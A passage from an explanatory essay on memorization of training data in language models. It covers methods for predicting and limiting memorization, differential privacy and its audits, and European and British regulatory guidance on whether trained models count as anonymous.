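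They propose judging progress by three increasingly demanding abilities: predicting a property of a model before training ends, intervening when a run is going wrong, and designing a run that reliably produces the desired result. Developers can already predict a model's average loss from smaller runs, and they use this to notice problems early. Their ability to predict memorization is still incomplete. Biderman and colleagues list predicting which specific sequences a large model will memorize, given its data in a fixed order, as an open problem.

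One of the four objections the paper answers is that engineering is enough, because large experiments and later fixes keep producing better systems. Biderman and colleagues agree that these methods work, but reply that without a predictive theory, developers cannot anticipate failures or rely on a fix at a larger scale. Others object that neural networks are too complicated or too random for useful theory. The paper replies that researchers have already found regularities, and that thermodynamics and genetics study random processes statistically.

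A newer objection is that AI systems could do the research themselves, without people needing to understand the results. Biderman and colleagues answer that this would produce models faster without explaining how they fail. Lastly, some safety researchers object that deployed systems need immediate protection. Biderman and colleagues agree that short-term measures are often necessary and present the study of training as a supplement to them, but they also blame many recurring safety failures on the habit of fixing models after training.

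The engineering objection is the hardest to dismiss for a company deciding whether to track memorization. The company could filter its data, remove duplicates and test the released model thoroughly without tracking how memorization changes during training. Studies of training have taught developers useful lessons, such as how much repetition and timing matter, but those lessons came from research models and did not require tracking every production run. The paper therefore makes a stronger case for more research on training than for permanent monitoring at each company.

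Changing the data during a run, as the paper suggests, can also come too late. If a text has eight copies, the developer could remove the last six after seeing the effect of the first two. But if the plumber's post appears only once, the model has already trained on it by the time any score rises. The developer could still change the data that comes next or return to an earlier checkpoint, but returning means paying to repeat that part of the run.

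### Predicting memorization before fine-tuning

A developer that could identify risky texts in advance could remove them before training. In *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026) tested whether such texts can be identified, using six kinds of text, including web pages, code, emails and conversations with chatbots. They fine-tuned a model once on a million sequences and recorded which ones it could then reproduce. They then trained a classifier to predict these sequences from how far each text compresses, the probability the base model assigns to it, and how much one trial training step on the text improves the base model's prediction of it. They discarded each trial step so that it would not affect the next test.

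For Pythia 1.4B, the AUC ranged from 0.900 for chatbot conversations to 0.999 for books. Those figures exclude duplicates and texts the base model could already reproduce, so text memorized beforehand does not explain them. The classifier also worked on models and kinds of text it had not trained on, with somewhat lower accuracy.

The practical value of these predictions depends heavily on the data. In a new sample of a million web sequences, the 1% with the highest predicted risk contained 94.6% of the sequences that Pythia later memorized. Prediction worked worst on the chatbot conversations, which came from real users and were some of the most personal text in the study. There, the top 1% contained only 7.2% of the memorized sequences, and the top 10% contained 37.5%.

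Borkar and colleagues then removed the riskiest texts and fine-tuned a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights again:

| Data | Memorized, full data | Random 10% removed | Riskiest 10% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 0.039% | 0.040% | 0% |
| Code | 3.72% | 3.65% | 1.87% |
| Chatbot conversations | 4.87% | 4.54% | 2.90% |

The model's accuracy on each of five standard tests changed by at most 1.7 percentage points, so the filter did little damage. However, removing the riskiest 10% only halved the rate of code memorization, even though the riskiest 10% of a separate sample had contained 86% of the code that Qwen memorized. Differences between the two tests may explain this, or the model may have memorized some of the remaining code because the riskiest code was gone, as happened with email addresses in the deletion experiments.

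The main benefit of prediction is that it warns the developer while the data can still be changed. It does not necessarily save compute. Calculating the trial step takes about 6 operations per weight and token, and scoring the text again takes 2 more, so running the full classifier on every text takes about as much compute as one pass of fine-tuning. The features that need only the base model's probabilities take about a third as much, and for Pythia they still gave AUCs of 0.865 to 0.995.

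Memorization is also harder to predict in larger models. When a classifier trained on results from a Qwen model with 0.5 billion weights predicted memorization in one with 14 billion, the AUC was 0.965 for web pages but 0.734 for chatbot conversations. The researchers estimate that the memorization rate grows as model size raised to a power between 0.39 and 0.83, depending on the data. That 28-fold increase in size would therefore multiply the rate by about 4 to 16.

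The classifier might not help the plumber much, because it predicts exact reproduction of 50 tokens, and the texts that pass this test tend to be predictable and easy to learn. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues examined short secrets and found that memorization increases when a model cannot work out the answer any other way. They generated numbers for invented job applicants by rules of varying difficulty. The model learned the easy rules and memorized almost none of their numbers, but when a rule was too hard, it memorized which number belonged to which applicant. No rule connects the digits 4471 to the plumber's name, so they are like the numbers from the hard rules.

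To measure this, they split the data randomly into two halves and trained a model on each. For a text in the first half, the advantage at token t is

TRAₜ = log p(xₜ | earlier tokens) − log p_ref(xₜ | earlier tokens),

where p is the model trained on that half and p_ref is the other model. Anything that both models could learn from their own data cancels out. A developer could calculate this at every fine-tuning checkpoint with only one extra model, which makes it a practical substitute for the many reference models that stronger membership tests use.

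These results also undermine a form of monitoring that takes less computation. Developers often stop fine-tuning when the average loss on held-out text is lowest. Stopping there did limit memorization, which otherwise kept rising until the model had made roughly ten times as many passes through the data. But it helped least with rare, unpredictable details inside otherwise learnable text, because a few such details hardly affect the average.

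The researchers therefore added a penalty during training for every token whose advantage exceeded a threshold. If every token in a ten-token address stayed within 0.1 nats of the reference, the whole address could be at most e (about 2.7) times as probable as under the reference model. Comparing the two models adds at most about a third to the computation needed for fine-tuning, and the reference model must also be trained. In models with up to 8 billion weights, the penalty brought memorization close to the level of an untrained model with little loss of performance. The penalty discourages larger gaps but doesn't rule them out, so a developer would still have to test the trained model.

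### Limiting leakage in advance

Differential privacy, which Google used for VaultGemma, provides a mathematical limit instead. In its usual form, each training step updates the weights as follows:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η × [average of clip(gᵢ) + noise].

Here η is the learning rate and gᵢ is the gradient from example i, which determines how that example would change the weights. The clip function limits the gradient's length to a fixed maximum.

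As with VaultGemma, the guarantee covers every checkpoint, because the developer adds up the privacy loss from all the updates as though an attacker could see each one. In the simplest version, if the updates have privacy losses ε₁ to ε_T, the whole sequence of weights has a privacy loss of at most ε₁ + … + ε_T. Developers use tighter bounds in practice. The same limit applies to anything calculated from those weights, including a merged model or the output of an attack that combines every checkpoint.

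The limit still holds after further training on other data. If the later text does not include the plumber's post, even a refresh full of similar addresses cannot make the model much more likely to reveal his address than if it had never trained on the post. Suppose a model trained without the post would have a one in 10,000 chance of producing the right digits, as would a person who knew the format. With ε = 2, training on the post could raise that chance to at most about one in 1,350, plus the tiny δ. Differential privacy therefore limits assisted memorization directly, which no test of the current weights can do.

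The guarantee is weaker if the post appears several times, and it does not cover stages that train on the post without the added noise. A second training run on the same post also weakens it. If each run has ε = 2, the combined limit is 4, which raises the maximum factor from 7.4 to 55.

If the developer keeps its checkpoints secret, the actual leakage may be lower than this calculation allows. *The Last Iterate Advantage* (2024) proposes a way to estimate how much the final weights alone leak. The estimate predicted audit results well when the researchers fine-tuned Gemma 2 on a set of conversations. But it is a heuristic, so it does not replace the guarantee, and it would no longer apply if someone obtained the earlier checkpoints.

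Panda and colleagues audited models they had fine-tuned with differential privacy at ε = 4. They created 1,000 planted strings, inserted half of them, and used only the final model's probabilities to guess which half. The number of correct guesses gives a lower bound on ε, because so many correct guesses would be implausible if ε were smaller. Their best bounds were about 1.3 at 95% confidence and about 1 at 99%.

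The true leakage could therefore lie anywhere between about 1 and 4. For someone guessing whether a particular text was in the data, starting from even odds, ε = 1 allows at most 73% accuracy and ε = 4 at most 98%. The audit could not have confirmed a value of 4, because with 100 guesses even a perfect score would have given a lower bound of only 2.99 at 99% confidence. Its low result therefore doesn't show that the theoretical value is four times too high. The audit also used only the last checkpoint, and an attacker with all of them would have more information.

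The choice of strings mattered here too. Random strings gave an average bound of 0.09 at 95% confidence, which would have made the same models look almost perfectly private. The successful audits also relied on training the model on each inserted string about 100 times. When the model trained on each string about once, the bound was zero.

Reduced performance remains the main obstacle to using differential privacy. In one of these experiments, perplexity rose from 16.7 without differential privacy to 23.3 with it. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that differential privacy eliminated most of the improvement from fine-tuning. A company might accept this for a small model trained on medical records, where one leak could be disastrous, but probably not for its leading general model.

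### What European regulators ask for

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not apply to anonymous information, so a developer has a strong reason to claim that its model is anonymous. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, explains how regulators should assess that claim in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The Board says that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous and that regulators should decide case by case.

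A developer has to show that personal data of people in the training set is very unlikely to be extracted directly from the model or obtained, intentionally or not, through queries, taking into account all the means that someone might reasonably use. The likelihood must be "insignificant" for any person in the data. An average memorization rate below 0.1% is therefore not enough, since the plumber's address could be among the data that was memorized.

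The opinion lists evidence that regulators may consider, including how the developer selected and filtered its data, whether it used differential privacy, and how well the model withstood attacks such as membership inference and the extraction of training text. Passing these tests is evidence of resistance only to the attacks the developer tried. Ideally, the developer's records should cover measures at all stages of the model's life and show who tested it, when, how and to what extent. If a regulator cannot confirm from the records that the measures were effective, it may conclude that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

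None of this requires a developer to score checkpoints during training. But dated results for the same texts, with controls, would be better evidence than a single extraction rate, especially if the developer repeated the tests after every update. The opinion also allows different levels of testing for public models and models that only employees can use. Stored checkpoints would normally belong to the second group, although the EDPB also asks regulators to consider unintended disclosure.

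A developer that does not claim anonymity needs a legal basis for using the data. Many rely on legitimate interest, which involves weighing the company's interests against those of the people concerned. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft adopted for consultation in July, recommends precise collection criteria, filters and the exclusion of certain websites. The law firm Reed Smith concludes that safeguards, including measures against memorization, make a developer significantly more likely to pass the balancing test.

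Bodies outside the EU are also developing guidance. In October 2026, Britain's Information Commission published its expectations for developers of generative models. Jameson writes in *Mind the gap* that these broadly match the EU's position but differ in their documentation requirements. Rijo (2026) reported in *Council of Europe drafts privacy rules for AI chatbots and agents* that the Council had drafted guidelines that address leaks of training data and planned to adopt them in November.

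The test for anonymity may change. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) were open for comment until 30 October, and the final version would replace the 2014 guidance on which the opinion relies, according to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). Under the draft, the same data can be anonymous for one organization and personal for another, depending on what each can realistically do with it. If regulators apply this reasoning to model weights, a model could be anonymous for a customer who has only the weights but not for the developer, which also has the training text to use as prompts and perhaps older checkpoints.
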